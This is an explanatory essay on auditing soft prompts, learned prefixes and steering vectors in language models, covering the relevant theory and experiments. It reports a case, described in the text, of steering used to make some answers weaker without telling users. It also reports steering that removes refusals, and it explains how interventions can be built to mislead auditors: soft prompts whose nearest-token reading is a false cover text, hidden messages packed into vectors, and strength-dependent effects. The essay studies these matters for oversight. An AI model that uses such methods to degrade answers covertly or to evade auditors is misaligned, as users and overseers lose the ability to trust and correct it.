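# Overseeing alignment interventions that are not written in natural language

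## What these interventions are and why they are hard to oversee

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies that deploy one usually want to adjust its behaviour after training, for example to make it refuse certain requests or stop flattering its users. This work is called alignment when it aims to keep the model acting as its developers and users intend. The most common tool is a written instruction, but a developer can also insert numbers directly into the model's computation. These numbers influence the output much as an instruction would, but they aren't written in words. They are called soft prompts, learned prefixes or steering vectors, depending on where they enter the model. All of these are *vector interventions*, meaning lists of numbers that change a model's behaviour without changing its trained weights.

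Vector interventions take little compute to make, and they sometimes work better than a written prompt. They are hard to check because the people responsible for a model can't read a list of numbers and object to it, as they could with a written instruction.

### What a written instruction allows

Most chat products start each conversation with a *system prompt*, ordinary prose that the developer places before the user's first message. For example, in a 2026 passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic tells its model Claude that access to two other Claude models stopped on June 12 and resumed on July 1, and instructs it to confirm this "accurately and matter-of-factly" if a user asks.

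Because the prompt is text, ordinary text tools work on it. For *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026), Willison split Anthropic's published prompts into separate files with dated revisions in git, which programmers use to track changes to code. He then wrote notes on the changes between two versions of Claude.

Outsiders have also caught bad instructions by reading them. In February 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Three months later somebody made another unauthorised change, this time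 to force a particular answer on a political topic. xAI then began publishing the prompts on a code-sharing site so that the public could comment on every change, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The users who caught the February change only had to read one line of the prompt, without running experiments or having access to the model's internals.

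A developer can leave a prompt unpublished even if it is readable, though. On the page *System prompts*, Anthropic says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions it does not publish. A prompt also shows only what the developer asked the model to do, and the model may not do it.

### How text moves through a model

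Software splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up an *embedding*, a vector that the model learned during training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of 32 layers.

At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. The idea of the residual stream goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The numbers that a model computes along the way, including the residual stream, are its *activations*.

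Part of each layer works on every position separately. A single neuron in that part contributes very little: it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The rest of the layer, called *attention*, moves information between positions. Each position produces a *query*, and that position and all earlier ones offer a *key* and a *value*. The better the query matches a key, the more of the matching value reaches the position that produced the query. With the keys stacked as the rows of a matrix $K$, the values as the rows of $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key:

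$$\text{attention}(q) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the position receives a weighted average of the values.

Normally every embedding, key and value descends from a token that somebody could read. A vector intervention puts in numbers that do not.

### Soft prompts

A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of learned vectors that a developer places among the input embeddings, usually in front of the user's text. Suppose the text has $n$ tokens and each embedding has $e$ numbers. The text then reaches the first layer as a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, the soft prompt is a matrix $P$ with $p$ rows of the same width, and the model receives

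$$[P; X] \in \mathbb{R}^{(p+n)\times e}$$

The layers process all $p+n$ rows in the same way. By contrast, researchers call an instruction made of ordinary, readable tokens a *hard prompt*.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced this form of the method. To make a soft prompt, a developer collects example inputs paired with the wanted outputs, and fills $P$ with starting values, either random or copied from the embeddings of real words. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples with $P$ in front. It then computes whether raising or lowering each number in $P$ would make the wanted outputs more probable, and moves each number a little in that direction. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train the model itself, but here the model's weights stay frozen. Lester and colleagues ran it for 30,000 steps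 per task on Google's T5 models. On the largest, with 11 billion parameters, soft prompts matched ordinary fine-tuning (retraining all the weights) on a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks. A soft prompt of five vectors for that model holds 20,480 numbers.

The training program scores $P$ only on the model's outputs and doesn't reward it for resembling language, so its vectors can end up anywhere in the embedding space. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests two reasons why the result is so hard to interpret. Token embeddings are sparse in a very large space, so a learned vector will probably be far from all of them, and the model wasn't trained on inputs from the regions between them. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token, the obvious way to read a soft prompt, is often misleading, as *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard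 LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) notes.

Kongsomjit and colleagues work with soft prompts of 20 vectors, or "virtual tokens", for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so a prompt contains 81,920. A person reading one number per second would need almost 23 hours to read them all and would learn nothing about what the prompt does.

### Learned prefixes

A soft prompt enters at the bottom of the model, and the layers compute everything above it. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had already gone further a few months before. A *learned prefix* supplies the attention part of every layer with extra keys and values, as if some earlier text had produced them:

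$$\text{attention}(q) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q\,[P_K; K]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[P_V; V]$$

$K$ and $V$ are computed from the actual text, while $P_K$ and $P_V$ are free parameters that differ at each layer and may not correspond to any text. In the 24-layer version of GPT-2, where a key and a value have 1,024 numbers each, one virtual token takes 49,152 numbers, compared with 1,024 in a soft prompt.

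Training again uses gradient descent on examples while the model's weights stay frozen. Li and Liang found that adjusting the prefix directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix and a network that expands it into the full prefix. After training, they kept only the full prefix.

They also ranked the methods by what they can express. A hard prompt can express the least, because each of its vectors has to equal the embedding of a real token. Free embeddings can express more, and a prefix can express the most. In one test, GPT-2 had to write a description of a restaurant from a table of facts. The full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference descriptions, and the best version that learned only embeddings scored 62.2. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, since the T5 results suggest that embeddings alone work well when the model is large. The ranking is still a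 problem for an overseer, because the extra expressive power comes from settings that a written prompt may not be able to reach.

### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a vector that a developer adds to the model's activations while it runs, most often to the residual stream at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at some position, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is a single number that sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The method rests on the observation that many behaviours and concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, correspond to directions in a model's activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little computation to apply.

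The simplest method requires no training. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but it continued with a declaration of love when they added this difference to its activations.

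A single pair gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. Each pair consists of the same two-option question $p$ followed by different answer letters, $c_+$ for the option that shows the behaviour and $c_-$ for its opposite. Writing $a_L$ for the activation at layer $L$ on the answer letter, and $D$ for the set of questions:

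$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

Since only the letter changes within a pair, the subtraction should cancel most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. One of their vectors targets sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When they asked Llama 2 about eating nothing but dessert, the model called this a great idea with the vector added at $\alpha = 2$ and declined to recommend the diet at $\alpha = -2$. Computing such a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

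Developers can also train $v$ by gradient descent, like a soft prompt, or take it from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare these sources in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They trained vectors that act on only a few tokens of the prompt, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt. An auditor therefore needs the layer, the positions and the strength $\alpha$ as well as the vector. Changing the strength alone can change what a vector does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths.

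An auditor can still read the contrasting prompts used to compute a difference vector. They show what its makers were trying to isolate, but not whether the subtraction isolated it. Likewise, an auditor can learn what a soft prompt was meant to do by reading its training examples, but can't tell from them whether it does that.

### Where the borders run

Vector interventions differ from retraining a model's weights and from inserting small trained layers between the existing ones. Lester and colleagues distinguish inserted layers, which change the function the model computes, from a soft prompt, which adds to the input and leaves that function fixed. A developer can therefore remove a vector intervention and have the original model back.

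The line is blurrier for steering vectors. Turner and colleagues liken theirs to "virtual bias terms", and adding the same vector at every position does have the same effect as changing a constant in the model's weights. A weight edit can also act like a steering vector. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model at mathematics by editing its weights, and *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. An inventory of the steering vectors a company applies could therefore miss one that somebody had built into the weights.

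A prompt can be made of tokens and still be unreadable. Patel and colleagues searched automatically for token strings that would make a small model sort film reviews into positive and negative. One result, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", reached 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also rewarded more natural-looking strings, the search produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which reached 71%. A company could publish such a prompt and anyone could compare versions of it, but nobody could dispute its instructions, because it contains none that a person can recognise.

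### What an overseer has to find out

Suppose a company gives an auditor a steering vector labeled "sycophancy" and says it subtracts this vector to make its model more candid. The auditor then has three questions to answer, and answering one does not answer the others.

An intervention's label describes its intended effect, but the actual effect may differ and can depend on the test. On 50 multiple-choice questions, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to sycophantic answers. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60. In free-form answers, adding the vector did raise sycophancy. The effect of other vectors varies between inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which a vector that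 has a sensible effect on some inputs fails on others, or even has the opposite effect.

*Does it do anything else?* Developers test for side effects. Turner and colleagues checked that steered models still knew ordinary facts. Panickssery and colleagues found little change on a broad test of knowledge, though text quality declined when the steering was stronger. Such tests catch the damage that someone thought to look for. A written instruction can also have unexpected effects, but its wording suggests where to look first. A list of 81,920 numbers gives no such hint, and if its maker wanted to conceal a second effect, the auditor has to search for it without knowing what it is.

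Anyone who can read can read a published system prompt. To check a vector intervention, someone has to know that it exists, have the numbers and settings, and be able to run the model they belong to, because the numbers mean nothing without it. Users of chat products typically meet none of these conditions. Even for someone who meets them all, the numbers are no more legible than the activations they alter, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes as "opaque to a human reader". *Behold Mythos!* recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards, listed steering vectors among the methods for making some answers about AI development less effective without notifying the user. Developers and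 researchers learned of the method from the system card, which Anthropic had chosen to publish, and protested. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) records that the company had made the safeguards visible by June 11.

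## What can be proved about vectors and text

An auditor who can't read a vector might look for a written prompt that has the same effect and read that instead. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that there is almost never a prompt that puts the model into exactly the same internal state as a steering vector does. The implications for oversight depend heavily on whether an auditor needs an exact match.

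### Every prompt has its own internal state

The proof builds on an earlier one about ordinary prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that two different prompts almost never lead a model to the same activation. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the activation at the last token of prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. If the weights start from random values and then go through any finite number of training steps, the following holds with probability one:

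$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

A function is *injective* if it never gives two different inputs the same output. To prove that the map from prompts to activations is injective, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. The operations in a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. They therefore need only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations, and they construct one. They then show that gradient descent also has zero probability of moving randomly chosen starting weights onto that set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same activation.

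The proof doesn't cover models with rounded (quantized) weights or non-smooth components, and anyone can force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Injectivity also makes it possible to recover a prompt from its activations. An algorithm called SipIt takes the activations at every position of one layer and tries each vocabulary token in the first position until one reproduces the first activation. It keeps that token and moves on to the second position. This works because the inputs are tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that if inputs can be arbitrary vectors, an input that reproduces a model's output may look nothing like the original. The guarantee of recovery therefore doesn't extend to soft prompts.

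### Steered states have no prompt

Mishra and colleagues ask the converse question of whether every activation comes from some prompt. If it did, the function would be *surjective*. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. Even without a length limit, one could list them all in order. Each prompt produces one activation per token position, but activation space is continuous, so almost none of its points come from a prompt.

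When steering adds a vector $v$ at every position, each steered activation also depends on the steered ones before it. If $v$ is random, it moves the activation to a random place, and the probability of landing on one of finitely many points is zero.

Developers usually compute a steering vector as the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, rather than picking it at random. The same weights then produce both the vector and the activations it changes, so the two might line up systematically. Mishra and colleagues rule this out by extending the earlier argument. A difference of averages is also a real-analytic function of the weights, so they only need to exhibit one setting of the weights in which no collision occurs. Their construction assumes that each set has at least two prompts, that the prompts differ in length, and that the prompts in a set don't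 all share a token at any position. Prompts to chat models usually all begin with the same marker, so the last assumption fails if taken literally. This is probably harmless, because the proof needs the assumption mainly to exclude cases where every prompt in one set has the same token at some position and every prompt in the other set has a different one there.

An adversary could also force a match by setting $v$ to the exact difference between the state being steered and the state that another prompt produces. The third theorem shows that the two runs almost surely separate again at the next token. The same should hold for a vector trained by gradient descent that happened to produce the same state as a prompt.

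The researchers tested the result on three open chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One of the two steering vectors made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and the other gave them an "evil" persona. Using ten test prompts for each vector, SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When the researchers accepted the nearest token anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and running it produced ordinary, unsteered answers. An auditor using this method would therefore learn what the user had asked but nothing about the intervention.

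SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so the second check used longer ones. The researchers placed up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers in front of the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other two models, the distance grew only slightly. Neither check can exclude every possible prompt, so the claim that no prompt reproduces the steered activations depends on the proof.

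### What an auditor needs from a text

The theorems apply even to tiny changes in a model's activations. If someone adds a random vector a billionth as long as a typical activation, no prompt produces the resulting state, yet the model's answers will hardly change, and the user's own prompt reproduces them almost perfectly. So we cannot infer how unusual a behaviour is from whether a prompt can produce the internal state. Mishra and colleagues overstate their result when they write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, since they proved only that no prompt produces the steered internal state. They leave open how close a prompt can come.

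For an auditor, it would be enough to have a text that has nearly the same effect on the model's answers as the vector, or a true description of what the vector does. The text doesn't have to produce an identical state.

Their own experiments show that text can produce the same output as steering from different internal states. When instructed to, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct copied a steered answer word for word, but its activations didn't match those under steering. Forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answers with "Here" raised the share without a standard refusal phrase from 3.8% to 92.8% on 572 harmful requests, compared with 99% under steering. Counting refusal phrases is a crude measure, because an answer that opens with "Here" is unlikely to contain one even if it is useless.

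On another version of the same model, trained to resist tampering with its activations, forcing "Here" never worked, but steering with a vector still succeeded on 91% of requests. Somebody who tested this version only with that text would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

A description can be true even if it has no effect as a prompt. In one experiment, an automatic prompt optimizer searched for text that would make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer as it did under refusal steering. It produced a prompt that told the model not to refuse and supplied the opening words of the answer, but the model still refused. A person reading that prompt would nevertheless have learned that the steering suppresses refusals. An auditor who judged the text only by its effect on the model would have rejected an accurate description.

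### What a learned prefix can change

The theorems above concern steering vectors, and Mishra and colleagues explicitly exclude soft prompts. A separate body of theory covers how much prefixes can change a model, but not whether a text could do the same.

A prefix can't change which parts of the user's text an attention layer considers most relevant, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). Take one attention head and a prefix with a single key and value. Let $o_i$ be the head's output at position $i$ without the prefix, $p_V$ the learned value, and $a_i$ the share of attention that position $i$ gives to the prefix. Then

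$$o_i' = a_i\,p_V + (1-a_i)\,o_i$$

This follows from the softmax. The prefix adds one term to the sum that normalizes the weights, so the weights on the real tokens all shrink by the same factor, $1-a_i$. If "tomato" attended mostly to "salad" before, it still does. The head's output moves towards a fixed vector, and the user's text affects only how far it moves. A longer prefix can move the output in more directions, at most one per prefix position, although the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined made little use of them.

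The same algebra applies to a written prompt placed before the user's text, so the limit applies to both written prompts and vector prefixes, but not to retraining. It holds only within a layer. The next layer computes its queries and keys from the shifted outputs, so its attention over the text can change.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on tiny models. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After full retraining, it sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a learned prefix instead, it scored 0%. Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. A model that had learned four tasks, and picked among them at random without a prefix, performed the intended task at least 90% of the time when given the right prefix. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine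 two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar limit in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by treating the model as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which training task it faces. For some target tasks, no prompt provides enough evidence, and only changing the weights helps.

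If these limits hold for large language models, a prefix can only bring out what the model already knows how to do. That would only partly reassure an overseer, because a large model has learned from its training text how to deceive and how to write malware. Petrov and colleagues caution that they mostly studied toy problems and don't know how far the limits apply to large models.

Four months later, the same researchers published a result that seems to conflict with the earlier one. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proved that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere (the surface of a ball in many dimensions) as closely as one likes. Each prefix position acts as a control point with an output value attached. The closer the input is to a control point, the more that point's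 value counts, so enough points can approximate any continuous function. For functions from whole sequences to whole sequences, the proof requires a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

The two results are compatible because they concern different models. The 2023 result is about what a prefix can do to a given trained model. In 2024 Petrov and colleagues chose the frozen weights so that the construction would work, and in the single-head case the input is one vector, so there is no attention pattern to rearrange. The prefix can also be very long. Their bound on its length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error and $m$ is the dimension of the sphere. At $m=8$, the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^{378}$, a number with 114 digits. A prefix of this length is certain to suffice,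 but a much shorter one might do.

Later work removed the need for specially chosen weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that a suitable soft prompt makes even a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions, though the prompt must be longer, its numbers larger or the network wider. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved that for some one-layer transformers, the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorize any dataset grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. Text is made of discrete tokens, and the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) lists approximating discrete functions by prompting as unexplored. So an overseer can't cite a theorem to show that a prefix is harmless,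 and nobody has proved that a prefix of practical length can make a trained language model produce arbitrary behavior.

### How much one vector can hold

A simple count gives a ceiling on how much information a vector can carry. At 16 bits each, the 4,096 numbers in an input vector for Llama-3.1-8B make $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so choosing one takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits. One vector could therefore specify at most

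$$\frac{65{,}536}{16.97} \approx 3{,}862 \text{ tokens}$$

while an ordinary token embedding specifies one.

By the same count, there are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than distinct vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, so some of those prompts must share a last-token activation once the computer rounds it. The injectivity theorem therefore doesn't hold for prompts of that length on real hardware. The proofs assume exact real numbers, so rounding also removes the guarantee that no prompt produces a steered state, though it doesn't show that such a prompt exists. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of Llama compressed to 4-bit numbers and again found no match.

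In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the ceiling a model can use. They froze the model and trained a single input vector for each text until the model reproduced the text from that vector. This is the same procedure as training a soft prompt, with one passage as the only target. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. For random words, which the model can't predict from context, the limit was 792 tokens.

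| Llama-3.1-8B, one vector | Tokens | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ceiling | 3,862 | 65,536 |
| Longest book passage reproduced | 1,568 | |
| Average gain over the model's own guesses, book passages | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Longest random word sequence reproduced | 792 | |

The 1,568 figure overstates the vector's contribution, since the model would have guessed some of those tokens without it. On average the vector added 1,094 correct tokens, 28% of the ceiling. Measured in bits, the gain was only about 7% of the ceiling, because a token of English carries much less than 17 bits for a model that predicts English well. The vector also takes more storage than the plain text it encodes.

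Even 7% is a lot compared with a written prompt. A 100-token description can convey at most 1,700 bits, about a third of what Kuratov and colleagues stored in a single vector. In their tests on smaller models, capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens. So a short description of a 20-vector soft prompt may be accurate and still leave out most of what the prompt could contain, including any hidden message. These measurements are for vectors trained to reproduce text, so they don't show how much a typical soft prompt holds. It may use very little of this capacity, because its makers train it to do a task.

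An auditor cannot easily tell from a vector's numbers which text it encodes. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same 64-token passage from different random starting points. The resulting vectors were often no more similar to each other than to vectors for other passages. In every case they examined, points on the straight line between two working vectors gave errors. A catalogue of known vectors would therefore be little help in recognising a new vector, even one that encoded the same text as a vector in the catalogue.

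## Interventions built to mislead a reader

An auditor who has only a soft prompt would probably start by reading the tokens closest to its vectors, a method called *nearest-token projection*. The equivalent shortcut for a steering vector is to test it at one strength, then assume that its effect grows with strength and stays the same when other vectors are added. Researchers have deliberately built interventions that defeat each shortcut.

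### A soft prompt that reads as anything

Some evidence supports reading the nearest tokens. Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens closest to each vector in their T5 soft prompts usually formed a cluster of related words. One vector was close to "technology", "technologies" and "technological", another to "entirely", "completely" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space showed no such clusters. Words like "science" and "engineering" came up often in prompts for a question-answering task in which about a fifth of the questions concerned nature or science. But the tokens made little sense when read in order, so at best they indicated a topic.

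The prompt waywardness hypothesis (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, *Prompt Waywardness*, 2021) is that for any task and any text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out that text and which performs the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. The text can even contradict the task. For example, a prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative could read as an instruction to flip the sentiment of a review.

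To find such prompts, they added a second term to the usual training objective. Let $P$ be the soft prompt, $\ell(P)$ its error on the task, $E$ the matrix of embeddings of the chosen text and $L$ the number of tokens in that text. Gradient descent then minimises

$$\ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E\rVert^2}{L}$$

The second term penalises distance from the chosen text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty. At $\gamma = 0$ the method is ordinary prompt tuning. At a very large $\gamma$ the vectors would stay very close to the text and perform the task badly. A value of 0.01 worked well for every task and text tested. Training started from the embeddings of the chosen text.

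The experiments used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, five classification tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of web pages, books and code. The table gives averages over all the texts and three training runs for each.

| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted prompt | Accuracy, misleading prompt | Word overlap with the chosen text |
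|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is wrong. One prompt for the five-class review task reached 50.5% accuracy while perfectly matching its target text, a line of program code that keeps a number within a range. In imperfect matches, the wrong word sometimes revealed the task, as when "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep" in another review prompt. Other wrong words, such as the name of the footballer Messi in a prompt for sorting news, did not help a reader.

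Instructions for other tasks reduced accuracy more than random sentences on all five tasks, perhaps because the model still responds slightly to an instruction that its input resembles. The largest average loss was only 3.3% of the unrestricted accuracy.

Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, but from about 14 tokens (the average length of the instructions) upward, the overlap was nearly perfect and the loss was small. Disguising a prompt caused less loss in larger models. On the two-class review task, the loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. This trend comes from four small models on one task, but it gives no reason to hope that the problem disappears with size.

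Khashabi and colleagues also trained prompts whose nearest tokens spelled out a correct description of the task. These lost about 1.6% of the accuracy of unrestricted prompts on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts that spelled out irrelevant text. Since the correct descriptions worked no better, an auditor can't take a prompt's good performance as a sign that its reading is right.

Part of the explanation is geometric. If $r$ is the distance from a token's embedding to the closest other embedding, every vector less than $r/2$ from the token's embedding is closer to it than to any other, so infinitely many vectors are read as that token. Khashabi and colleagues prove this for any proper measure of distance. Their experiments matched vectors to tokens by dot product, which is not a proper measure of distance, but the vectors that share a reading still fill whole regions. The geometry doesn't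 explain why a region around an unrelated word should contain vectors that perform the task well. They suggest this is because the network is deep, and its many layers can turn small differences in the input into large differences in the output.

The experiments cover only classification and one family of models, so they support the hypothesis in those settings but fall well short of showing that it holds for "any task and any text". They do show that nearest-token projection can't certify a soft prompt. Training and testing a misleading prompt took only about six minutes per run. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a vendor who reassures customers with the harmless reading of a prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly.

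### Vectors far from any word

Khashabi and colleagues forced their vectors to stay close to real words. Ordinary prompt tuning doesn't do this, and Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They concluded that comparing a soft prompt directly with text may be misleading. If a vector is far from every token, the nearest one may mean very little.

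An auditor who trusts a reading only when each vector lies close to its token can still be misled. The prompts that Khashabi and colleagues built would pass this test because the training objective rewarded closeness. The test would also reject the cases that Bailey and colleagues describe. Closeness therefore doesn't make a reading correct, although a large distance can be a sign that the reading is arbitrary. Better methods of translating soft prompts into text have to use what the prompt does as well as where its vectors lie.

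### One direction, four behaviours

To interpret a steering vector, people rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the assumption behind steering that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. They rarely try to read the vector through its nearest tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, describes two parts of the hypothesis, which Hewitt quotes. Under "composition as addition", a model represents a combination of concepts as the sum of their vectors. Under "intensity as scaling", a longer vector in the same direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present.

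*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) attributes a more formal version of the hypothesis to Park and colleagues. This version adds that concepts that don't logically interfere can lie at right angles to one another, under a suitable definition of angle. Changing one would then leave the others unchanged. The paper also explains why this can fail. Three independent concepts can't all be at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so moving along one must affect at least one other. The same happens whenever a model has more independent concepts than dimensions.

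Hewitt's two experiments go further than this kind of interference. The first produced the vector, mentioned earlier, whose task depends on its strength. One of its four tasks is to make the model answer in a negative tone. At each of the four strengths, the vector steers for one task and none of the other three, so its strength can't be a measure of how much of one concept is present.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors together:

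$$v_1 \to \text{task 1}, \qquad v_2 \to \text{task 2}, \qquad v_1 + v_2 \to \text{task 3}$$

If addition were composition, the sum should produce some mixture of tasks 1 and 2, but it steers for an unrelated third task.

Both results are possible because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear. As the strength $\alpha$ grows, the steered activation moves along a straight line, and later layers can respond differently at different points on it. Gradient descent only has to find a line that passes through four suitable points. Similarly, $v_1$, $v_2$ and their sum give three separate points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the model can respond differently to each.

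If an auditor tests a vector at strength 1 and the company later raises it to 3, the vector could produce a new behaviour rather than a stronger version of the one the auditor saw, as Hewitt's vector shows. Applying several approved vectors at once could also produce a new behaviour. Ten vectors, each at a single fixed strength, allow 1,023 different combinations, and ten separate audits cover only ten of them. An auditor would need to test the combinations and strengths that the company uses, and test again when they change.

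### Whether optimised vectors count

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can object that these vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent can exploit any quirk of the network that serves its objective. A difference between average activations comes from states the model reaches when processing ordinary text, so it may be more likely to match something the model uses.

Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to call the other vectors more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object, and it isn't clear that it corresponds to a single concept. Several studies he cites also found that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. If they were excluded, the hypothesis wouldn't cover some of the most effective steering vectors. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition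 of naturalness may rule out his counterexamples, and he invites anyone who disagrees with him to provide one and show that it does.

This reply seems right about gradient descent in general, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Hewitt trained his vectors specifically to have several unrelated effects. A developer who trains a vector for one purpose isn't training it to have unrelated effects, even when using the same algorithm, so we can't tell from the experiments whether that vector's behaviour would change at another strength. But the objection matters less when the auditor doesn't trust the maker, because a maker who wants to mislead an auditor has no reason to use only natural vectors.

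The experiments are also compatible with a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which only some features are linear rather than all of them. Hewitt takes this distinction from Smith's post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Some directions may well behave as the hypothesis predicts. Hewitt advises treating linearity as a useful approximation in some contexts and relying on strong evaluations for safety.

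### How often reading fails in good faith

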